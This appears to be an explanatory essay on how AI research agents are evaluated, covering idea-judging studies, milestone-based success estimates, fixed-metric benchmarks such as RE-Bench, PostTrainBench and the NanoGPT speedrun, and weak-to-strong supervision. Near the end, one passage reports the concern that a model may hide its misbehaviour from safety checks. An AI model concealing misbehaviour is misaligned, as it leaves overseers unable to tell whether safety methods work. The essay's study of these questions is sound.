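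The exact scores are uncertain because the two AI judges disagreed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's complete papers got 5.90 from the Claude judge and 3.50 from the Gemini judge. When Chen and colleagues ran AI Scientist-v2, another system that writes whole papers, on the same ten tasks, the Gemini judge preferred AI Scientist-v2, while the Claude judge preferred Chen and colleagues' own system. They also compared the AI judges with ten human experts and found no statistically significant evidence that an AI judge and a human disagreed more than two humans did. That result doesn't establish that the AI judges agree with humans as well as humans agree with each other. Still, both judges gave every model's complete papers an average score below the threshold of 6.

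Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the experiments failed because the ideas weren't feasible with the available resources, leaving the coding agent with experiments it couldn't run. A judge who reads only the idea has to guess whether it's feasible.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well such guesses hold up. In an earlier study, the same team had found that experts rated research ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. For the new study, they recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. They gave each researcher a random idea from that person's preferred topics without revealing its source. The researchers could change details such as datasets or baselines, but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, then handed in their code and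 a short paper. Finally, 58 expert reviewers scored the projects, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

| Rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and the AI ideas lost their lead. The study doesn't establish that the human ideas ended up better. With one score per idea, the difference after execution isn't statistically significant on any measure. It becomes significant on most of them if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but reviews of the same project aren't independent.

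Reviewers rated the two groups about equally for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea, so poor execution of the AI ideas is an unlikely explanation. Part of the explanation is that reviewers judging untested ideas often assumed the method would work. One thought an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", and admitted that this was hard to predict. Once there were results, nearly all reviewers took them into account, and they also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs. Some AI ideas had won points with plans that were too expensive. Six called for people, such as native speakers of various languages, to assess a model's output, and the researchers replaced this with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusion.

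The biggest problem with using idea scores is that ratings before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. The ratings before execution therefore don't reliably identify the best ideas. Subtracting a point or two from every AI idea's score could correct for reviewers who were too generous to all of them, but it wouldn't fix the ranking. The idea-prediction test by Wen and colleagues avoids this problem because the results already exist.

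The study covered only ideas for new ways to prompt language models, and one person had to be able to test each idea within three months. Si and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to ideas that need complex modelling or large training runs. Newer models have also long since surpassed the one that produced the AI ideas. They may well have better ideas, but reviewers who judge those ideas before anyone tests them still have to guess whether they work.

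### Estimating success from milestones

Testers who want to know the chance of complete success can run the whole task many times, but that gets expensive when success is rare. If an agent succeeds once in 400 attempts on average, 100 attempts will all fail 78% of the time, and the testers won't know whether the true rate is one in 400 or one in a million.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way round this in 2024. They divide a task into ordered milestones and start the agent at each milestone as if it had completed everything before it. The estimate for the whole task is a product:

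$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\times P(M_2\mid M_1)\times\cdots\times P(M_n\mid M_{n-1}).$$

Here $P(M_2\mid M_1)$ is the chance of reaching the second milestone from the first. This formula improves on multiplying average scores because it doesn't assume that failures are independent. If an agent that gets through the first stage is also more likely to get through the second, a test that starts from the agent's own successful first stages accounts for that. In the example of one success in 400, the agent might pass each of two milestones one time in 20. A hundred attempts at each should give about five successes per milestone, enough for a rough estimate. Højmark and colleagues prove that breaking a task into milestones makes the estimate less variable, as long as every milestone is necessary.

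Multiplying milestone success rates can turn a small number of failures into a strong claim. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a task called "Implement paper", which Phuong and colleagues had divided into four milestones. Two early Gemini models, working without guidance, failed all ten attempts at each milestone. From these failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. Ten failures at the undivided task would have given a limit of about 28% by the same kind of calculation. The limit is much lower with milestones because four rates of 28% multiply to less than 1%, and the four true rates are unlikely to all be as high as their limits.

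Such a strict limit depends on two assumptions. One is that the prepared starting points resemble those the agent would reach by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* warns that this need not be true. Phuong and colleagues used solutions written by people. In the web-page project, a careful engineer's filter might be much easier to build an experiment on than the agent's own, with its odd file names and a bug that shows up only on long pages. The estimate for the later milestones would then be too high. The stage tests in MLR-Bench have a similar weakness, because they also give the agent work it didn't produce in that attempt.

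The other assumption is that the agent can't succeed without passing every milestone in the listed order. Højmark and colleagues tested this on ten tasks that involved running code, working at a command line, and solving logic and mathematics problems. Most came from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. For each task, they compared the success rate over 100 complete attempts with an estimate based on 100 attempts at each milestone. They mostly used GPT-4o, and they started the later milestones from the agent's own successful runs, which largely avoids unrepresentative starting points.

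The researchers then graded the complete attempts in two ways. Under the strict rule, an attempt succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. The milestone estimates worked well under this rule, and the true success rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate was outside the interval on seven tasks, because the agents succeeded more often than the estimates predicted.

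### Succeeding without a listed step

These extra successes came from agents that reached the right answer without following the listed milestones. A milestone sequence describes one way to solve a task, and there are often others. For example, when a program has several bugs, it may not matter which one the agent fixes first. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks in which each step depended on the one before, which should have suited the method. They expect the error to grow as tasks become more complex. None of the ten tasks was AI research, so the experiment didn't measure how large the error would be there.

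It is easy to see how it would arise, however. Suppose the team with the web-page filter requires the agent to write code that finds repeated sentences. The agent discovers that another group has already published the same collection of pages, filtered by the same rule. It checks a sample, trains one model on the filtered pages and one on the originals, and answers the question correctly. It wrote no filter, so it fails those items, and under a rule that every step must succeed it fails the project. If the listed route works 35% of the time and an alternative like this rescues 30% of the remaining attempts, the true success rate is

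$$0.35 + 0.65\times 0.30 \approx 0.55.$$

EXP-Bench is open to the same objection, since it grades agents against the design in the original paper. About 8% of the recorded design failures were for adding something the original didn't have, such as another type of neural network or extra settings. Many of these additions were no doubt mistakes, but an extra comparison can also be good practice. So the 0.5% is how often agents fully matched the original experiment. The share of attempts that answered the question in some other sound way could be higher, but the published scores don't show by how much.

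Grading only the conclusion doesn't solve this, because an agent can guess it. Whether the filter improves the model is a yes-or-no question, so an agent that guesses without training anything will be right about half the time if both answers are equally likely. In EXP-Bench, o3-mini reached the correct conclusion on 21.0% of tasks but got the design, code and conclusion all correct on only 1.4%.

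A better rule would require only the steps needed to trust the result. Both models must have finished training on equal amounts of text, or the comparison is meaningless. Writing the filter is the usual way to get filtered pages, but a rubric could accept pages from any source the agent has checked. Testers would have to decide which steps are required before they see the agent's work. They may also forget a step that the project needs, and then even a perfect score would not mean that the project had succeeded.

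## Why might research not break down into a fixed list of subtasks?

Testers who grade research by subtask have to decide in advance which steps count. With an open-ended question, where neither the method nor the measure of success is fixed beforehand, it may be impossible to do this well. The argument for that view has five premises:

1. A project's steps become clear only afterwards, and a published paper leaves out many of them.
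2. Much of the skill lies between the steps, in deciding what to try next, what evidence would settle the question and when to start over.
3. The value of one piece of work depends on the other pieces.
4. Researchers partly work out what counts as success as they go along.
5. The list of tasks changes as AI takes over some of them.

If the five premises hold, an agent could pass every item on a carefully written list and still be a poor researcher. All of them are at least partly true, but they weaken subtask-based evaluation less than they might seem to. Research managers routinely divide projects, and testers have found ways to grade some of the judgement that earlier lists left out.

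### What a published paper leaves out

PaperBench and EXP-Bench derive their subtasks from published papers, which are an incomplete record of how the research happened. The biologist Peter Medawar made the classic case for this in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964). He argued that the standard paper, even when its facts are accurate, presents results as if the scientist had collected observations with an open mind and only then wondered what they meant. In practice, he argued, scientists start with an expectation about the outcome, which determines which experiments they run and which observations they treat as relevant. (The printed text is dated 1964, but Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, date the BBC talk to 1963.)

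Medawar divided research into two acts. First, a scientist guesses a hypothesis, and Medawar thought no logical method could produce that guess. Then she works out what else would be true if the guess were right and tests those predictions, which she can do rigorously.

A rubric built from a paper covers the work of testing ideas much better than the work of guessing which ideas to test. In the web-page project, the paper would give only the final rule, with its limit of a fifth for repeated sentences. The team may have first tried a rule based on page length, which made no difference, and then a limit of a tenth, which threw out too many song lyrics and legal documents. An agent that replicates the paper is given a choice that the team might have needed a month to reach.

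This objection applies to lists drawn from papers, but testers can also use a team's old versions of its code, its messages, and its logs of sessions with agents, which record choices that never reach the paper. Testers can also use a list written after the research is done to grade someone else's attempt at the same question.

Deciding how to score dead ends is harder for testers than finding them. If the rubric includes the item "tests a rule based on page length", an agent that wastes two days on that rule gets credit, while an agent that sees at once why it won't work gets none. If testers leave the item out, the rubric again describes only the successful route.

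### Testing the decisions between steps

Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents can't do some parts of research by "hill-climbing", which means making small changes and keeping whatever raises a score. These parts include choosing a set of hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising that an approach has failed and starting again. The agents in their shadow evaluations did the last of these badly. Anthropic says its researchers still have an advantage over its Claude models in similar skills: picking worthwhile problems, judging whether a result is reliable and noticing that an approach won't work.

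Rubric items for such decisions are difficult to write. Suppose the team's first comparison finds no difference between the two models. The team could train larger models, look for a bug in the filter, try a stricter rule or drop the idea. An item could check whether the agent trained a larger model, but that is the right step only if the first models were too small to benefit from the filter. If the agent is right to drop the idea, it leaves very little to grade.

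An evaluation can get around this by making the decision itself the subtask. Anthropic did this using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour that set the session back. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

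The 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so any sensible alternative had a head start, and the company says itself that the comparison isn't like for like. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. As a rough illustration, suppose a share $p$ of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves. The model then makes the better proposal in a share

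$$0.64\,p + 0.20\,(1-p)$$

of all decisions. This is above one half only if $p$ is above 68%, and experienced researchers presumably don't go wrong two times out of three.

The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

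The judge's verdicts are also limited because the judge knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody carried out the model's proposal. In the study by Si and colleagues, AI ideas lost their lead over human ideas once people had tried them out, and a proposed next step could likewise turn out worse than it looked. The test also presents the model with a decision to make, whereas a researcher in the middle of a session has to notice when to stop and think.

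### Predicting which idea will work

Tests that compare predictions with actual results avoid the problem of untried proposals. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described two ideas with the same goal to AI systems, such as two methods for getting round a model's safety training, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took both ideas in each pair, and their results, from the same published paper so that differences in set-up between papers wouldn't distort the comparison. The right answer was the idea that won on more benchmarks. The final test had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

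Models without special training did about as well as chance. The scoring may partly explain this, because an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising earlier papers. This system got 77% right.

They also compared the system with 25 experts on 45 pairs from research on language processing. The system got 29 right. A majority vote of five experts on each pair got 22 right, slightly fewer than half, and picking the best expert for each topic after the fact gave 27. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, so the result reflects their quick impressions more than what a researcher would conclude after a week with the problem.

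Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts the system might be using, such as preferring longer descriptions or more complicated methods. Its accuracy averaged 68.5% on pairs where a suspected shortcut favored the wrong idea, so it probably learned something beyond those shortcuts, although the team can't rule out others. On 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, it got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

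The test starts late in the research process, after someone has chosen the goal and the benchmarks, thought of both ideas and found at least one worth publishing. The system doesn't have to consider what either idea would cost or whether both are a waste of time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has the same limits but trains much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), models choose between two next directions for a particular project. The study treats this as a different task from forecasting, which is reasonable because an experiment with an uncertain outcome may be the most informative one to run.

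### Letting the model choose the experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) goes further by running the experiments that models choose. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it tests the last two. Each of its eight tasks gives the model a problem and a score to improve. The model describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The model then decides what to try next, and this continues until it has used 40 hours on a single H100 GPU or 120 hours have passed.

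Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same coding agent, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn compare models with this baseline by how much computing time they need. If the expert takes 20 GPU hours to reach a score and the model takes 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, with the expert's pay accounting for most of the difference.

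In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

*TasteVal* is good evidence that testers can measure judgement separately from coding. It doesn't cover the choice of problem, which is harder to score because nobody knows in advance which problems will matter. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares agents' proposals with the work of human research communities. Across more than 90,000 proposals, agents fell well short of this reference, and they matched human papers more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches. Adding more proposals didn't close the gap. But this measures agreement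 with what people published, so an agent that proposed a better direction than the rest of the field would lose points for it.

*rTaste* (2026) studies some of the same questions with small experiments. An agent reads a new paper, proposes five small tests of where the work could go next, forecasts the outcomes and ranks the tests. Three language models then audit the results. The agent's first choice matched the test the auditors valued most more often than a random pick would have. Random choice is a weak baseline, however, and the result still depends on the judgment of AI models.

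### Pieces that depend on one another

A project can also go badly when every piece of it is good, because the value of a piece depends on what else the team has done and learned. Suppose the repetition filter needs 30 days to process the full collection of web pages, and a week of engineering would cut this to 10. That week's work saves 20 days if the filter improves the model, but nothing if it doesn't, because nobody will then process the full collection. Before the first experiment, when the team gives the filter a one-in-ten chance of improving the model, the expected saving is two days. After a clear positive result, it is 20 days. A rubric would give the faster filter the same weight whether the agent wrote it before or after that result.

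Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, described the same difficulty in an architect's work in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). In his account, the architect breaks a house down into a floor plan and a structure, then breaks the structure down into support, roofing, heating and so on, and works on one part at a time. She may overlook connections between the parts. A later decision can undo an earlier solution, and the finished design may violate a requirement it met a month before. The order also matters, since an architect who starts with the façade will end up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms.

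But Simon wanted to explain how people solve such problems, and much of his answer is that they divide them up. He quotes a naval administrator's account of how Britain designed a new battleship. Senior officers set the speed, range and armour in general terms. Naval constructors drew the approximate shape of the hull, engineers placed the machinery, the ordnance department decided the positions of the guns, and so on through some fourteen departments. Each department had a fairly well defined job, even though the overall design problem was not well defined. Research managers do much the same when they ask one person to prepare the data and another to write the training code, and an agent that can take over either job is useful to them.

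The battleship account also includes people who decided how to divide the work into jobs. Late in the process, the departments' requirements usually turned out to conflict, and their representatives met to agree on compromises. In a subtask-based evaluation, the rubric's writers have already divided the work, so an agent never has to bring conflicting requirements together and work out a compromise.

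Jaffe and Sherburn have some evidence on whether dividing the work makes agents worse at research. They compared their usual set-up, where one agent plans and another writes code, with a single agent doing both jobs. Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84 in the divided set-up and 0.80 by itself, so division did no measurable harm, though the uncertainty is large enough to hide a substantial difference in either direction. The two agents also exchanged instructions and reports for every experiment, so the result supports dividing research between colleagues who talk constantly, but tells us less about using a list of subtasks written before the work began.

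### Working out what success means

Simon listed several conditions that a perfectly well structured problem would meet. The most important one for evaluation is that there is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Other conditions are that the problem solver can represent every possible move and predict exactly what each move will do in the real world.

An architect designing an original house has no such test at the start. Her client tells her the family's size and the budget, and she discovers other requirements along the way. When she gets to the heating, for example, she remembers how cold the winters are and works out how much heat the walls will lose. At any given time she is working on a clear problem, but the problem keeps changing. Simon calls such work "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large".

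The web-page project could also change in this way. The team planned to compare the two models by their errors on unseen text. If that text comes from the same unfiltered collection, it will include repetitive pages, which the model trained on such pages will predict better. The filter could therefore make the model more useful but worsen its score. A researcher who notices this will look for a fairer test, which changes the project's definition of success. Under a rubric written on the first day, that change would count as a departure from the plan.

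Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses a simple model to work out what this means for people who delegate work to agents. A task consists of $E$ decisions. For a share $\nu$ of them, the agent can't infer what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. Checking the output, correcting errors and dividing up the work also take effort in proportion to the size of the task, with constants $c_v$, $c_c$ and $c_d$. The total human effort is

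$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E.$$

A better agent reduces the numbers in the brackets, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort. The model assumes that the person knows what she wants from the start. Liang points out that in exploratory work she discovers what she wants during the task, so she has to react to results as well as give instructions.

Liang thinks the model would most likely fail because agents learn during a task. If the chance that the agent needs guidance is 30% for every decision, 1,000 decisions require about 300 instructions. If the chance instead falls as the agent learns, to $1/t$ at decision number $t$, the same task requires between seven and eight. The steady growth in effort comes mostly from the model's assumptions, as Liang also says, so we can't use the equation to determine which case is closer to the truth.

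*TasteVal* tests how agents perform without a clear measure of success on four tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the model only that a score existed. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Both models built their own test data in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. These tasks are still easier than deciding what the score should be, because someone else had already chosen it.

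Simon conceded that much of the effort in solving problems goes into structuring them. This gives sceptics some support, since most benchmarks give the agent a problem that someone has already structured. But Simon was optimistic about AI. He thought that even chess and theorem proving fail some of the conditions for a well structured problem, and that no real boundary separates well structured problems from ill structured ones. In his view, a program with a large memory and a way to recognise when something in it becomes relevant could handle both without any fundamentally new method. If he was right, the lack of a settled standard of success makes research hard to grade with a fixed list, but it doesn't show that agents can't do the research.

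### When AI takes over items on the list

Even a perfect list of today's research tasks would go out of date. People may write less code and check more experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that this checking could take more work and become harder, because agents can produce more experiments and code than people did, agents' mistakes may be harder to notice, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors.

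Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, and that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

If a list's weights come from how researchers spend their time, automation can make those weights outdated. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, with 20 for writing code, 4 for checking results and 16 for everything else. Agents cut the coding to 2 hours, but they produce so much that checking takes 12. She now works 30 hours for at least the same output, and checking has gone from 10% of her work to 40%. A test with the old weights would still give half its points for coding, which now takes one fifteenth of her time.

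Testers can respond by updating the list. The new tasks are often easy to test, for instance by planting a mistake in an experiment and asking an agent to find it. Anthropic ran a similar test with real mistakes by having Claude review past changes to the company's code. It found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so agents are already taking over some of the checking too. But when the list changes, scores from different years no longer measure the same thing, which makes progress harder to follow.

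### Can an incomplete list still predict success?

An incomplete list of subtasks can still be useful. A driving test doesn't cover icy roads or burst tyres, but it works if the people who pass can usually cope with them. Similarly, an agent's scores on coding and replication could predict how well it does the parts of research that nobody has listed, provided that the abilities needed for both improve together.

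Jaffe and Sherburn's results allow a partial check. They plotted each model's compute multiplier against its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, and two straight lines on a logarithmic scale fitted the data closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit). General capability therefore correlates closely with the ability to choose experiments. But the models' release dates fit the multipliers just as well ($R^2 = 0.96$), so it is unclear whether one ability predicts the other or newer models are simply better at both.

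The relationship also changed abruptly with the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Before then, the compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, and afterwards with every 4.6. A forecaster using the earlier trend would have expected a 10-point gain to increase the multiplier by a factor of about 1.6, but the actual factor was about 4.5. In this case, relying on the general score would have meant underestimating judgement, while sceptics worry about overestimating it.

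Once companies train agents on the listed tasks, as Paleka expects them to do where the tasks have clear scores, the listed skills may improve much faster than the other skills research requires. The scores could then overstate how well agents do on whole projects. Testers can check this only by continuing to compare the scores with results on whole projects, at least for a few agents in each generation.

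### How much do the missing items matter?

Even if the sceptics are right that fixed lists miss important parts of research, AI progress might not depend much on those parts. Anthropic argues that ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that progress in between mostly comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. On this view, researchers could spend their time on the small share of the work that sets the direction, while agents do everything else.

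*TasteVal* gives this argument some support. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the submissions that models had chosen as their final results. None contained a component new to the literature, and most either followed a known recipe or combined known parts. Of the human submissions, 92% did the same and the other 8% changed a known part. Opus 5.5 could therefore beat the experts without inventing a new component, at least on problems with a clear score and a limit of 40 GPU hours.

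The weak point in Anthropic's argument is the phrase "seeing what breaks", because deciding what is broken, which fault matters and whether a fix has worked all take judgement. Anthropic describes everyday research as largely a chain of decisions about the next step, and its models usually did worse at those decisions than a researcher who was on the right track. The items missing from a list of subtasks may therefore be spread through the routine work, and agents would need them even if nobody had a big new idea for years.

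Forecasts can depend heavily on who is right. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will reach various levels of capability, the estimated probability that better research taste alone would make AI progress feed on itself rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as quickly in leading companies' research as on the study's eight tasks, and they say the result is an upper bound if skills such as choosing problems improve more slowly.

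Kirgis and colleagues, whose tests concern open-ended questions, say they don't know how much leading AI development depends on such research. It probably varies with the goal. A team that wants to make training cheaper already has a number to improve, and agents can work on it continuously. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that safety is harder to measure, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour, which makes it difficult to tell whether a safety method has worked. If so, agents that are good only at improving a given number would speed up capabilities work more than safety work.

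## What does improving a fixed metric show?

The simplest outcome-based evaluation gives an agent a goal, a budget and a program that scores the result. For example, the team in the web-page project told the agent to make the model's error on unseen text as low as possible. The agent has the scoring method in advance and may improve its score in any way the rules allow. Nobody has to write a list of steps or read the agent's work to grade it.

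By 2026, agents had beaten human experts on several of these fixed-metric tasks. How impressive that is depends heavily on what the humans were doing. A score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with good research.

### The same task for people and agents

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, set the pattern for these tests. In each of its seven environments, the agent starts from a working but mediocre solution and tries to improve its score. In one environment, the agent has to write a faster GPU program, and in another it has to build a language model without certain standard operations, such as division. METR gave the same tasks to 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The experts were allowed to use language models, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a post about a different benchmark.

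The raw results come in different units, so METR rescales them:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{x-x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{ref}}-x_{\text{start}}}.$$

Here $x$ is the result, $x_{\text{start}}$ is the result of the starting solution, and $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the result of a strong solution METR prepared. If the starting program takes 100 seconds, the reference takes 60 and the agent's version takes 70, the agent scores 0.75. Some tasks take the logarithm of the raw result first. Of the experts' attempts, 82% scored above 0 and 24% scored 1 or more.

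With two hours per environment, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. But nobody worked for 32 hours straight. METR pooled separate attempts and counted the best one, so scores in the longest comparison depend on variety between attempts as well as persistence.

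Companies have since replaced those models several times, but the results still show that a comparison at one time limit can reverse at another, as it also did in PaperBench.

### Ten hours to train a model

Post-training turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can do it. An agent gets a small base model (one that hasn't had any post-training), a target benchmark, a single H100 GPU and ten hours. It can use the internet, but it gets no starter code or training data. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions or submit a different model, and an AI judge checks for violations. The overall score is a weighted average across all 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks.

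In one log, Claude Opus 4.5 spent almost six hours on a training job with 203,000 examples, which timed out 38% of the way through. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, found a missing file and used the remaining time for a slightly larger run. After 9 hours and 20 minutes, it had raised the trained model's score on Python problems from 0 to 37.3%, for $4.62 in model fees.

The best agent overall was Claude Opus 4.6.

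| | Overall | Function calling | School maths | Competition maths | Python problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% | 1.5% | 20.4% | 1.7% | 12.8% |
| Base models with examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 1.7% | 45.0% | 5.1% | 31.5% |
| Base models after training by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 75.9% | 41.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 29.2% | 71.5% |

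Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average, but the second row is a more demanding comparison because it gives the base models a few examples in the prompt. Base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, and the examples fix much of this without any training. Opus 4.6 beat this baseline by 5.1 points. By the benchmark's weighting formula, function calling (writing correct commands for other software) contributed about 5.5 points, so the models Opus 4.6 trained did slightly worse than the baseline on the other six benchmarks combined.

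Agents did beat the developers' versions in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where Google's own version scores 67%. Google had far more computing power, but it was building a general assistant, while the agent was training for only one benchmark. Rank and colleagues draw the same distinction. They expect agents to reach about 30% overall fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They think approaching the developers' 51% will probably take harder techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

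These scores date from March 2026 and are probably too low for the best systems now. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored only 9.9%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) uses the same benchmark to compare newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that have raised results by adding structure to the agent's work. One of them, AutoTrainess, gives the agent explicit procedures for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. People designed those procedures, so some of the improvement came from human work rather than from the agent.

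### A race with a long human record

Ten hours is short for a research project, but the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible, allows much longer tests. METR (2026) considers such contests especially useful when the task resembles real AI R&D and many people have already competed, because the contest records then give a rough idea of how much human effort each improvement took.

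Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, has used a version of the contest in which entrants try to reach a fixed error in as few training steps as possible, changing only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training) and related settings. In its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), 18 models made 153 attempts without internet access, each with eight H200 GPUs. The models started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps and were told only that a better one existed. The lowest number of steps claimed by a human was 2,600.

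Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best result. These are five of them.

| | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
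| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 looks large partly because Fable 5 ran three times as long. After 24 hours the two were 35 steps apart, which is less than the typical difference of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model. Prime Intellect also launched at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising. We therefore can't use the table to rank models with similar results, but the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is much too large to be chance.

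Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and they differed mostly in how they tested them. Weaker models rejected a whole family of methods after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was wrong. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results, removed components that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas when the recipe changed. When Fable 5 could gain nothing more from single changes, it tried pairs of changes that had each hurt on their own and found some that helped together.

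Access to other people's work seems to matter a lot. In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930, beating the human record of 2,990 at the time. Those agents could read human entries as people posted them, and staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. In a separate run, the agents had to come up with their own new ideas, and neither improved on the baseline. When GPT-5.5 worked without the internet in August, it reached only 3,234 steps, but it also had much less time, so the comparison isn't clean. Cutting the internet connection also doesn't remove what a model learned in training, and Prime Intellect notes that every winning ingredient resembles something already published.

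In July 2026, METR published a comparison of what progress costs when made by people and by agents using six AI models, based on a version of the speedrun that rewards shorter training time. METR estimates the budget above which people become better value than agents, which it calls the expenditure horizon. According to The Decoder, interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by Claude Opus 4.6 both suggested that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR put their expenditure horizon between $0 and $3,000. As in RE-Bench, people got more out of a larger budget than agents did. However, the estimate of what people cost is very uncertain, and METR describes the agents' runs as preliminary.

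### An open problem with a number attached

The speedrun has a long list of known tricks, whereas Anthropic chose a problem on which earlier methods had made little progress. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, as people would have to do if they supervised an AI system more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model as the teacher and a model about eight times larger as the student. The student had to learn which of two chat replies people prefer.

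They measured the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student taught by the weak model}-\text{weak model}}{\text{student taught with correct answers}-\text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model gets 60% of test questions right and a student trained on correct answers gets 80%, a method that brings the student to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

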